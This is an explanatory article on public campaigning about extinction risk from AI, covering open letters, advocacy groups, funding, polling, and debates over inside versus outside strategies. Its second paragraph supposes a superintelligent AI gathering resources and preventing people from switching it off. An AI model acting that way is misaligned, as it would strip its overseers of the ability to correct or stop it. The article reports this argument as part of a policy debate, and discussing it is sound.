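# Activism and public campaigning on existential risk from AI

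## AI risk campaigners and the choice before them

Activism on existential risk from artificial intelligence is the effort to persuade governments, companies and the public that advanced AI could end humanity, and to get them to act. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Researchers discussed the danger mostly among themselves for two decades before anyone organised a public campaign, and most of the groups campaigning now date from 2023 or later. Their members more or less agree about the danger but disagree, at times bitterly, about what to do about it.

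The argument that AI could cause human extinction is roughly this. Companies train their AI systems on vast quantities of data instead of programming them line by line, and nobody can yet tell from examining a trained system what goals, if any, it has. Engineers can correct a wrong goal while the systems are weaker than people, but several companies aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. A superintelligent system whose goals conflicted with human survival would have reason to gather resources and prevent anyone from switching it off, and people might well fail to stop it. It would need only competence, not malice or consciousness. Competition increases the danger because a company that stops to check its work expects a rival to overtake it. Many researchers put the chance of extinction at around 10%, some think it is close to certain,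 and others regard the whole scenario as a distraction.

### From private advice to open letters

For years, people who worried about existential risk from AI followed an inside strategy, seeking change through private access to officials, experts and companies. They took jobs at AI labs, in government and at think tanks. *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, credits this approach with the transparency rules in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the UK's AI Security Institute and parts of the EU's AI Act. It also notes that these gains were fragile, since the Trump administration rescinded the order. An outside strategy, which hardly anyone tried before 2023, pursues the same ends through public pressure, using campaigns, protests and elections.

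One reason is that few people in the field would discuss slowing AI down. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, described a community that had spent well over a decade on the very ambitious plan of designing a safe superintelligence, yet dismissed not building a dangerous one as too ambitious. The objections she had collected were fairly serious: a slowdown in the United States might hand the lead to more reckless developers, worldwide coordination looked hopeless, and agitation would alienate friends inside the AI companies whose goodwill mattered for safety. Grace replied that societies routinely hold back valuable technologies, such as human cloning, out of caution. She added that the phrase "slow down AI" made people think of sabotage, when most of the available means were mundane, such as going on television, writing opinion pieces and helping people who were already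 concerned to organise. She said she had no strong view on whether any of this should happen, but thought "probably" was a better first guess than "of course not".

Three months later the subject was on front pages. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the halt to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the letter did not call for a ban on AI research in general or the withdrawal of products already on sale. Campaigners have since used "pause" in a more demanding sense, to mean a halt, usually by international treaty, to training more capable general AI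 systems until developers can make them safely.

Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the launch, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The institute's page now lists 31,810. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories to ask what their signatures meant. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had expected a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not share the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the text. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. The signatories wanted to get the attention of regulators, the public, and developers who might welcome an excuse for caution. Only about a quarter of those approached took part, and they were early, expert signatories,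 so the findings can't be generalized to the other thirty thousand. They are still good reason not to treat a signature on the letter as support for the extinction argument.

No pause followed, and OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of the extinction argument, had objected that six months was far too short and that the halt should be indefinite. Timnit Gebru, who researches the harms of existing AI systems, and others had objected that the signatories were amplifying science fiction and neglecting people whom AI was already hurting.

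The next statement avoided the first letter's difficulty by asking for almost nothing. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists. The organisation says on the statement's web page that it wanted to create common knowledge, so that experts who privately took the risk seriously could see how many others did too. Anyone who signed the statement endorsed the extinction worry, which makes it better evidence of expert concern than the pause letter. But it commits nobody to a policy, and sceptics suspected the company heads of advertising the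 power of their own products.

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The institute had earlier called for a six-month pause, but this prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories included Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon, formerly Donald Trump's strategist. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed. The Center for AI Safety put the early total at over 50,000 names, and the Future of Life Institute has since listed 134,015. In March 2026 the institute followed with a broader Pro-Human AI Declaration,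 which repeats the call for a prohibition among demands on child safety, jobs and corporate liability. More than a million people had signed it by September.

Campaigners call an incident a trigger event when it suddenly raises public attention and opens a short period in which policy can change. Autumn 2026 looks like such a period. Researchers resigned from leading companies with public warnings, and even heads of those companies called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. In September, several world leaders called for pacing and coordination in their speeches at the United Nations. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) welcomed these calls but pressed for something more practical. Video creators who claim over 300 million subscribers between them asked their audiences to sign Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a pledge for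 "a global slowdown through international agreements". After the midterm elections in November, the Future of Life Institute's head of US policy declared victory in *The pro-human movement is winning* (Kleinman, 2026), though this is a campaigner's reading of the results. Two weeks later, the institute was gathering prominent names against a single company in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Recursive self-improvement here means AI building its own successors.

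### The groups and their money

The Future of Life Institute is the oldest of the groups that specialise in public statements. The physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and two colleagues founded it in 2014. It now also lobbies and advertises. The Center for AI Safety, under Dan Hendrycks, combines technical research with advocacy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, researched the mathematics of safe AI for most of its history and now argues publicly for an international halt.

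Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* sets out who split from whom among the younger groups. ControlAI, a 2023 offshoot of Connor Leahy's AI startup Conjecture, buys advertising, which once included a blimp, and asks legislators to sign a statement on extinction risk. It holds no demonstrations. PauseAI, a network of local groups started by the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma in 2023, organises small, strictly legal protests. Holly Elmore, a former animal welfare activist, leads its American counterpart, PauseAI US. The Montreal professor David Krueger launched Evitable in 2025 to inform and organise the public. He had also proposed the idea of a one-sentence statement to the Center for AI Safety.

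Stop AI began in 2024. According to PauseAI, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it because PauseAI's leaders would not let them break the law. They wanted to take direct action, which means confronting a target themselves, such as with a blockade or sit-in, instead of asking an authority to act. In February 2025, police arrested three Stop AI members who had blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. Stop AI describes such acts as civil disobedience, in which people break the law openly and nonviolently to press a political demand and accept the penalty. It is disputed whether these acts help or harm the rest of the movement through the radical flank effect, in which a more radical group raises or lowers support for a moderate group in the same movement.

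Funding is concentrated, and the main funder of AI safety work in general is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a grantmaker backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. ControlAI has published a long criticism of Coefficient Giving. The Future of Life Institute began its research grants in 2015 with $10 million from Musk, and a gift of cryptocurrency from the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin brought its endowment to about $665 million in 2021. Both organisations also support some of the journalism on the subject. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, and the institute funds Transformer's publisher. On the other side, investors and technology executives put more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes candidates who favour tighter rules.

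### What people tell pollsters

In polls, American opinion is on the campaigners' side. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys for the statistics site Our World in Data. It includes only probability samples, in which the pollster picks respondents at random rather than letting anyone join. All five found more Americans negative than positive about AI. Roser also reports a sixth result, from Quinnipiac in September 2026, which is the closest to a direct measure of existential worry. The table compares the main figures with those from a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), and those from the Pew Research Center (2026).

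| Pollster and date | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned |
| AP-NORC, published 8 October 2026 | Is AI developing too fast, too slow or about right? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Pew, 22–28 June 2026 | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more concerned or more excited? | 52% more concerned, 37% equally both, 9% more excited |
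| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March 2026 | Will AI do more harm or more good? | 55% more harm, 34% more good |
| Ipsos, 9–13 October 2026 | Is AI good or bad for society? | 17% "extremely bad", 2% "extremely good" |

Roser takes the Quinnipiac result to mean that most Americans believe AI could threaten human survival. That goes a little further than the question, which names the danger first, and people can be somewhat concerned about something they think is unlikely. Support for government action is firmer. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a similar share wanted it to protect workers. Labow (2026) put both findings at the top of the centre's summary in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Pew's June survey found the worry in both parties, among 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans.

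Trends are less favorable to the campaigns. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, to 52% by early August 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% in every Pew Research Center survey since. The pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk both came out during the rise, but chatbots also entered ordinary life in those months, and the figures can't separate the two effects. The autumn of 2026 did not obviously change minds about pace either. In February, 63% already thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The comparison with AP-NORC is rough because Pew recorded a "not sure" answer and AP-NORC reported none.

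Polls that campaigners release deserve more caution. The Future of Life Institute published one with its superintelligence statement. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for it by text message and online panel (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). According to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 64% opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% favoured the unregulated status quo. In the same release, Tegmark turned the 5% into "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 64% is the safer figure, because the 95% counts everyone who did not pick the status quo as an opponent.

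Surveys outside the United States have found broadly similar attitudes. In Britain, 72% of respondents told the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body on technology and society, that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in its 2023 survey. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes an international Gallup study in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future.

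None of these questions measures salience, which is how important people consider an issue relative to others. A voter may be very concerned about AI and still choose a candidate based on food prices. Politicians respond to voters who visibly care about an issue and whom they expect to remember it at elections, and a large majority in a poll may include few such voters.

### Five positions

The groups disagree about how to turn agreement into action. Each has its own theory of change, an account of how its actions will lead to the result it wants. People who work inside institutions expect a few officials and engineers to make the decisions that matter, and to listen to people they trust. ControlAI and MIRI want to tell lawmakers and the public about extinction in plain words, because they think most of them have never heard the case put directly. PauseAI wants a lawful mass movement because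 it distrusts industry and thinks private advice is too weak against industry's money. Stop AI thinks lawful protest is too easy to ignore. A fifth position is that nobody should campaign on extinction at all. Some who hold it, like Gebru, think the subject draws attention away from present harms. Others share the worry about advanced AI but expect a popular movement to harm the policy debate; the writer Anton Leicht predicts that it would end up promoting "untractable or misguided proposals".

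Campaigners disagree partly because of values or temperament, but much of the disagreement depends on questions of fact. Civil disobedience makes little sense if disruption loses a cause more support than the publicity gains, and a lawful movement needs its marches to persuade people who aren't marching. Those who speak plainly about extinction are betting that this message moves people at least as well as talk of jobs or children would. Every advocate of a pause assumes that societies can hold back a profitable technology, as Grace believed they often had. If public pressure seldom influences the people who write laws and train models, the advisers inside institutions have the better plan, however large the majorities in the polls.

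## The case for working inside institutions

People who favour an inside strategy point out that governments often settle the details of technical policy before voters have heard of them, which gives expert advice unusual weight. In political science, an epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share beliefs and a policy aim. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applied the idea to AI researchers. Earlier work suggested that experts persuade most easily when the issue is uncertain but prominent, when they can reach decision-makers, when respected data exist, when the decision is still at an early or technical stage, and when they are more credible and united than their opponents. Nuclear scientists and strategists influenced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 in this way. In 2020 AI researchers seemed well placed too. A group of 52 experts had written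 ethics guidelines for the European Commission, and the commissioner Margrethe Vestager had indicated that EU regulation would build on their work.

Belfield expected this window to narrow as the subject became less new and more political. Opponents of public activism think activism closes the window sooner and puts nothing as useful in its place.

### Credibility with officials

*Don't associate AI safety with activism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people increasingly see activists as "defect-bots", a game theory term for players who never cooperate, because activists for other causes have attacked artworks, blocked roads and lied about their opponents. The author shares PauseAI's goal, likes the members they have met, and acknowledges that the group does none of this. But PauseAI borrows the look of groups that do, and the author expects it to repel more people than it attracts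 and to make the public trust the arguments less.

The evidence for this is thin. One reader found the post too shallow to change anyone's mind. A PauseAI protester from Britain, where large marches take place most weeks, objected that onlookers' opinions of marchers depend mostly on whether they agree with the marchers. A defender of the post, when asked why anyone should think otherwise, admitted relying on impressions. The protester added that politicians sometimes ask lobbyists where the protests are if the issue is so important, though that may just be an excuse.

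Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, written in late summer 2025, makes the argument more carefully. It argues that few people outside the field know much about it, so a protest in the news may be the first thing they learn. Opponents will then hold every group working on the same subject, often with the same funders, responsible for the protesters' worst moments. Leicht accepts that radical groups can help moderate ones, but only when people see the two as clearly separate, and shared funding makes that unlikely. Something like this has since happened. Transformer reported that when a threat purportedly made by a senior member of Stop AI put OpenAI's San Francisco offices into lockdown, PauseAI as well as Stop AI issued a statement condemning violence.

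Leicht also argues that organised campaigning could make even genuine anger about AI look paid for. A senator who hears from 5,000 worried people cares less about their votes than about the much larger mood they seem to represent, and can't infer that mood if donors recruited them. Leicht believes 99 senators voted against a federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 because the opposition looked spontaneous and the moratorium's supporters had no good answer to it. The argument has force, although senators can now use polls of random samples to check whether the callers' views are widely shared.

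Activists may also damage relations with the companies. According to *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, they tend to tell dramatic stories about enemies because such stories attract attention. That would matter to anyone who needs the goodwill of company staff, but the claim rests largely on private conversations that nobody else can check.

### Party politics

*You're an AI expert, not an influencer* illustrates the danger of partisanship with an imaginary expert called Steve, who takes the anti-worm side in a political quarrel about worms and later tries to warn pro-worm politicians about AI. The industry can quote Steve on worms instead of answering the warning, and then use the same tactic against Steve's colleagues. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* makes the related point that when somebody announces that an asteroid is coming and also gives opinions on zoning,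 listeners wonder whether the asteroid is real.

Both posts warn against side causes, so their objection applies to a discreet adviser who posts about housing policy but not to a march that keeps strictly to extinction. It counts against campaigning itself only if campaigns can't keep to one subject, or if prominence alone makes the parties take sides. *The current AI strategic landscape*, by a long-standing campaigner for economic equality and lower emissions, concedes that a split between left and right is almost inevitably coming and would mean "a lot of trouble". The split had not come by June 2026, when the Pew Research Center found only a modest gap between Democrats and Republicans in concern about AI.

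Work inside institutions is also exposed to party politics. Advisers who win over one administration may see the next one undo their work, as happened with Biden's executive order on AI.

### Slogans and false alarms

Leicht's most original objection is that a mass movement may struggle to change its demands as the technology changes. Nobody yet knows which rules would make advanced AI safe, and the answer keeps shifting. It depends, for example, on how close Chinese developers are and on how computing power is divided between training models and running them. A movement built on a halt at the level of GPT-4, or on a legal threshold of 10²⁵ computing operations in training, would by now be defending an unworkable demand. Specialists can drop such a demand quickly, but people who joined a movement to support it may feel betrayed. The Brexit campaign united voters with very different motives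 behind a single demand, and nobody managed to carry them over to another cause afterwards. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because they could judge their success by the number of deaths, but there is no comparable measure for extinction risk.

A commenter under *Don't associate AI safety with activism* objected that a halt to training alone would let chip production continue, leaving developers with a large stock of unused hardware when the halt ended. The commenter preferred to cap data centres and chip production, which is harder to put in a slogan. Instead of a movement, Leicht proposes a mix of narrow groups, each speaking for people with a definite interest. The model for these groups is Encode, a youth organisation that made progress by working on legislation against child sexual abuse material.

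PauseAI's organisers reply that they want a large constituency that understands catastrophic risk, and that they leave the details of policy to specialist groups. In Germany, PauseAI has one lobbyist whom legislators can call to find out what it is asking for. A supporter compares this with the American civil rights movement, whose leaders could tell politicians which concessions would satisfy it. Leicht had anticipated this division of labour and thinks it fails, because the looser the link between voters and a particular bill, the easier it is for politicians to satisfy them with something useless. That objection seems right for legislation full of technical thresholds, but it is less convincing for an international halt, because governments' unwillingness has so far been a bigger obstacle than the drafting.

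Warnings, like demands, can go out of date. Companies have gone far beyond the point at which the pause letter asked them to stop, and humanity has survived, so an official who remembers the letter may discount the next one. But the letter did not predict that the next model would be fatal, and a few quiet years are weak evidence against a modest risk. If the chance of extinction is 10% over a decade, spread evenly, the chance of surviving any three years is 0.9 to the power 0.3, or about 97%. Someone who saw no danger would have put it at 100%, so three quiet years do little to favor one view over the other. They are strong evidence against an estimate of a 90% chance of catastrophe within those three years, which implied only a 10% chance of avoiding it.

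The risk of false alarms is therefore a good reason to avoid giving confident dates, but not to keep quiet. Private advisers have the advantage that they can correct a mistake with the few people who heard it, but if they turn out to be right, few people will know that they warned anyone. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, writes that researchers had predicted, years or even decades ahead, most of the harms now appearing.

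### Who ends up steering a movement

A movement that needs many supporters will recruit people who care about jobs or the environment, or who dislike large technology companies. Leicht expects them to take over the movement, since their causes are easier to explain and to win votes with. The worry has some basis, as a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half the people who join care much less about extinction than about other grievances. The director says the group always brings conversations with politicians and journalists back to extinction.

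In August 2026, some sceptics of a global halt made a more pointed version of this argument. They said that campaigners can gather political will but are not especially skilled politicians, and that more skilled people will soon take control of that will for their own purposes. Their example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created in 1887 to protect the public from the railway companies. On their reading, the railways ended up using it to suppress competition.

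The leading AI companies could form a consortium for industry self-regulation. If public pressure then produced an official panel to decide which AI research may go ahead, the consortium could obtain a place on it. The panel could forbid everyone else's research while the companies continued their own under a respectable name such as alignment research. An international treaty might contain the same exemption. The companies would still be building superintelligence, but with fewer rivals and a legal privilege to defend.

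PauseAI's organisers accept that this could happen. They distinguish between a loose group of people who occasionally sign something and an organisation whose members know exactly what they want and why. They argue that a precise demand makes tampering easier to spot, and that committed members are harder to placate with a sham. They also cite a meeting of their national chapters at which someone proposed guidelines for ethical investment in AI companies. Within minutes, a representative with experience of climate campaigning warned that companies could exploit such guidelines, and gave examples of greenwashing. This is a small example, and a movement of millions could not vet every proposal that way.

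Other defenders of a halt answered that a cartel might at least race less than open competitors would, and that the objection applies to any attempt at regulation. The person who had passed the argument on agreed that it was no reason to give up, but thought private negotiation somewhat safer because fewer people can seize control of it. The railway analogy seems to merit a different reply, because in the sceptics' own account the industry captured the regulator after the law had passed, presumably through steady private contact with officials, which is also an inside strategy. An organised public that kept watching might have made capture harder.

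Public anger would not disappear if the experts declined to organise it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, written after an attack that some opponents of AI celebrated, suggests that the experts' mistake was to sound the alarm before building a broad coalition to turn people's fear into political action.

### What company staff can bargain with

Employees have influence inside companies that advisers lack, because the companies need their work. Belfield traced this influence to scarce talent and a shared culture. Estimates of the number of AI specialists worldwide ranged from 22,400 to 300,000, and newcomers to the industry could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Researchers also met at the same few conferences. Management could not easily replace people who refused a project together.

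The best-known success came at Google. In March 2018 the public learned that the company was working on Project Maven, a US Defense Department AI programme. About 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest in April, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. That November, 20,000 employees and contractors joined a one-day strike over sexual harassment, which helped end compulsory private arbitration for full-time staff. But employees found it exhausting to fight one project at a time. Two of them, organising against a censored search engine for China, called it "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

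Belfield also listed what could weaken staff: a growing supply of trained people, a shift from research to more routine work, a larger profession whose members have less in common, and non-disclosure agreements that stop people speaking even after they leave. Belfield did not list AI systems that do the work themselves. These systems now write much of the leading companies' code, so ordinary programmers' threat to stop work must be weaker than in 2018. The people who choose research directions or judge whether a model is fit for release are harder to replace. Their leverage will probably shrink too as AI takes over more of the research, which is a reason to use it soon.

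Employees' demands have also grown. Google could drop Maven at little cost to its business, but a company that stopped training better models would be giving up its main product. Staff are also less united about the race between companies than they were about weapons. But they still have knowledge that outsiders lack, and people listen when they share it.

### Staying or leaving

Jacob Coxon found that audience on 8 September 2026. The 27-year-old researcher, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned, announced that he was leaving the industry, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people saw his posts. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure it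 was under, though he did not call it fake. He also objected to private companies deciding by themselves whether to build self-improving AI.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend), replied the next day that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone at ">10% within the next decade", a personal judgement not based on measurement. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. The admission carried weight because solving the problem was his job and he was staying in it.

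One argument for staying at an AI company is that employees can speak plainly about the danger and keep working on it. Bengio acknowledges that staff have far more information and resources than the public. If the most worried people leave, less worried people will probably replace them, and the company will continue with fewer internal objections. Many employees also believe that if their own company stopped, a less careful one would take the lead.

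Bengio's open letter of 8 October, addressed to researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work, asks them to leave anyway. He rejects the argument from competition, both between companies and between the United States and China, because he thinks none of the competitors is prepared to build AI safely. He thinks safety teams are not slowing the race enough and that their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of releasing the next model. He also distrusts the reasons people give themselves, writing that for years he believed what he needed to believe to continue the research he loved. He quotes Coxon's description of colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable and kept working, even though they thought it might well spiral out of control.

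David Robinson's departure from OpenAI after three and a half years gives some support to the view that insiders have little influence. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes him as the person who wrote the safety reports for twelve product launches. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI releases a product, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, which he said "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He added that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable, and he wanted AI companies to work with the rigour of nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. One man's account can't show that nobody inside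 has influence, but Robinson was well placed to notice if careful reports were changing how the company worked.

Researchers who leave an AI company do not have to become protesters. Bengio, as well as warning about the companies, wants researchers to come to organisations like LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to it. A researcher could accept his argument about the companies and still think activism is a mistake.

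A resignation also uses up much of a person's leverage at once. Coxon's drew enormous attention, but later ones may draw less, and people who have left can no longer refuse to do the work. By Belfield's reasoning, a credible threat by many scarce researchers to leave together should give them more leverage than the same number of separate resignations. Nothing in these cases suggests that staff have organised such a threat. Individual departures have still had some effect. *OpenAI safety employee resigns* (Syzov, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, credits Coxon's with starting a wider debate, during which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for more cautious development and the heads of AI companies signed a non-binding safety pledge with President Trump.

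## The case for warning lawmakers and the public in plain words

Coxon told the public in posts what worried researchers had mostly been telling one another. ControlAI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute think people should routinely speak this openly, and that lawmakers should hear the warnings before a resignation makes the news. None of the three relies on street protest. ControlAI's policy advisers work mainly through private meetings, where they tell legislators that superintelligence could cause human extinction and then ask for a signature.

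### The argument for candour

Alfour (2026), who originated ControlAI's plan, argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that most politicians and most of the public have never heard of superintelligence or the extinction risk. He thinks most AI policy organisations behave as if these people had heard the case and needed persuading. That would explain why the organisations worry so much about respectability and the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice without seeming extreme. If the obstacle is ignorance, someone only has to tell people about the risk.

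MIRI came to a similar view after two decades of technical research. Its 2024 communications strategy, by Gretta Duleba, aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and addressed policymakers, their advisers and the general public. Nate Soares, MIRI's president and a co-author of its 2025 book on extinction, explained the reasoning in an essay that year, *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He urged people to say what they actually believe, especially if they work in AI policy. He argued that listeners take their cue from the speaker's manner, so officials learn to see extinction as a shameful topic when an adviser seems embarrassed to mention it.

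An official also judges how serious a danger is by what the adviser requests. Someone who hears only a proposal for transparency reports will reasonably assume that such reports can handle the danger. If the adviser privately expects extinction, the official now has a false belief, even if everything the adviser said was true. When the same adviser later asks for a halt, the official may well wonder what changed. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, adds that countries will not make the real sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence without genuine conviction, which an argument about some lesser danger is unlikely to produce.

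This is a good argument against concealment, but it doesn't support MIRI's specific demands. A researcher who puts the risk at 10% can say so, and may favour something well short of a shutdown. The argument also doesn't show that blunt warnings persuade better, since an official who hears an extreme claim may conclude that the speaker is unreliable. There is some anecdotal evidence that indirect appeals don't work well. A PauseAI organiser who had hoped to recruit people through other grievances got no response from a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI.

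ControlAI criticises both the more cautious groups and their main funder, Coefficient Giving. By Transformer's count, ControlAI devotes more than 500 words to criticising the funder in the explanation of its plan. A dominant funder can make a whole field cautious without giving instructions, because groups that hope for grants will guess what it likes. But concentrated funding has not silenced the candid groups. The Future of Life Institute, for example, has a large endowment of its own.

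### From cold email to public signature

ControlAI calls its method the Direct Institutional Plan. Its staff draft policies against superintelligence and the technologies that would lead to it, then try to inform everyone in the democratic process who could help enact them. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, gives the fullest account of how this works in Britain.

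ControlAI began writing to British parliamentarians in December 2024, with no existing contacts. It gave those who agreed to meet a one-to-one briefing on extinction risk, then asked them to sign a statement. Of the politicians it met who had not already backed the campaign, about 48.5% did so afterwards. ControlAI then published their names. Supporters who were willing to do more made their own public statements and raised the issue in parliament, while the group approached their colleagues.

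Publishing the names is meant to make it easier for more legislators to sign, because those who privately worry about AI can see that others have already said they do. Samuel Buteau, who runs ControlAI's work in Canada, had earlier tried to start what he called a "preference cascade" among researchers, in which each person who speaks openly makes it safer for others to do the same.

The British statement is milder than the briefing. It attributes the warning about extinction to Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads. Its own claim is only that "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security", and its signatories ask the government to deliver the binding regulation it had already promised. A politician could sign this while thinking extinction very unlikely, so the signatures show a willingness to be associated with the warning more than belief in it.

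By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. lgonza and a co-author rank ControlAI's campaign among the fastest of its kind in recent British politics, at about 94 parliamentarians a year. Zero Hour, a small group that wants a climate and nature law, gained about 45 a year, and the People's Pledge, which campaigned in 2011 for a referendum on EU membership, gained the support of 87 MPs in about a year.

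The comparison somewhat favours ControlAI, because the People's Pledge total covers only MPs, while about half of ControlAI's Westminster supporters sat in the House of Lords. Counting only MPs, ControlAI recruited roughly 35 a year. At about 70 Westminster supporters a year in total, it still recruited faster than Zero Hour, which is impressive for an unknown group with an unfamiliar message. The assessment also comes from people with ties to ControlAI. Its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and they disclose that ControlAI could comment on their draft.

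Recruitment seems to have slowed since. A signatory writing in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (December 2025) counted more than 100 supporters. By August 2026, the total on ControlAI's own website, *Superintelligent AI*, was still only "over 125". A cascade should speed up as more names appear, and these figures show no sign of one in Britain so far, though ControlAI may have shifted its effort from collecting signatures to drafting legislation.

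The group asks for more in Canada than in Britain. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* describes a statement calling on Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime prohibiting superintelligence. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, Buteau, writing as Ishual (2026), reported on 27 November that he had personally briefed more than 135 lawmakers, nearly a third of the Canadian parliament, in over 200 sessions. More than 40 parliamentarians publicly support the statement, about three for every ten he briefed, compared with nearly half in Britain. The two rates are not strictly comparable, but one would expect fewer politicians to endorse a ban than to endorse regulation.

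Work elsewhere is at an earlier stage. By May, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff had briefed 18 members of the US Congress and aides in more than 90 congressional offices, and one person was working in Germany. In August, ControlAI said it had briefed more than 400 lawmakers across the four countries.

Miotti's summary of the group's results calls its budget small but gives no figure, so staff time is the best available measure of cost. About three advisers worked on the British parliament for sixteen months, a total of about four working years. Each signature took about eight working days of their time. Counting the time of all 9 to 15 employees would raise that to between 24 and 40 days, though many of them were doing other work.

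### Advertising, video and journalism

The other half of the strategy, alongside the briefings, is publicity. Miotti reports that in the period to January 2026, ControlAI's work resulted in 18 media publications, and 14 videos were made with creators who have more than 20 million subscribers in total. Not every subscriber watches every video, so the audience could have been much smaller. More than 30,000 people used the group's online tools to send over 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers.

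On its website, ControlAI partly credits those messages for its support in Parliament, but their contribution was probably small. lgonza and the co-author estimate that emails alone produced between 5 and 10 of the 125 British signatures. ControlAI recruited most of the signatories through private meetings, which is closer to the inside strategy than the group's criticism of cautious advisers might suggest.

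Opinion articles let campaigners make demands that the British statement leaves out. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in Time in September, Miotti (2026) argued that governments should act now instead of waiting for another "warning shot", an incident serious enough to alarm people but not to destroy them. PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) made a similar demand to Westminster readers. The Future of Life Institute also reaches people directly through its newsletter, which includes videos for readers to share. The newsletter had more than 65,000 subscribers when *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again* (2025) went out.

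People often speak frankly on podcasts, and sometimes recklessly, and a group that values its access to officials has to answer for what its spokespeople have said on air. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, host of the For Humanity podcast, as director of public engagement. It soon parted ways with him after it emerged that he had called burning down AI labs the "proper reaction" to the risk, according to Transformer. Sherman later started his own organisation to talk to the public about extinction.

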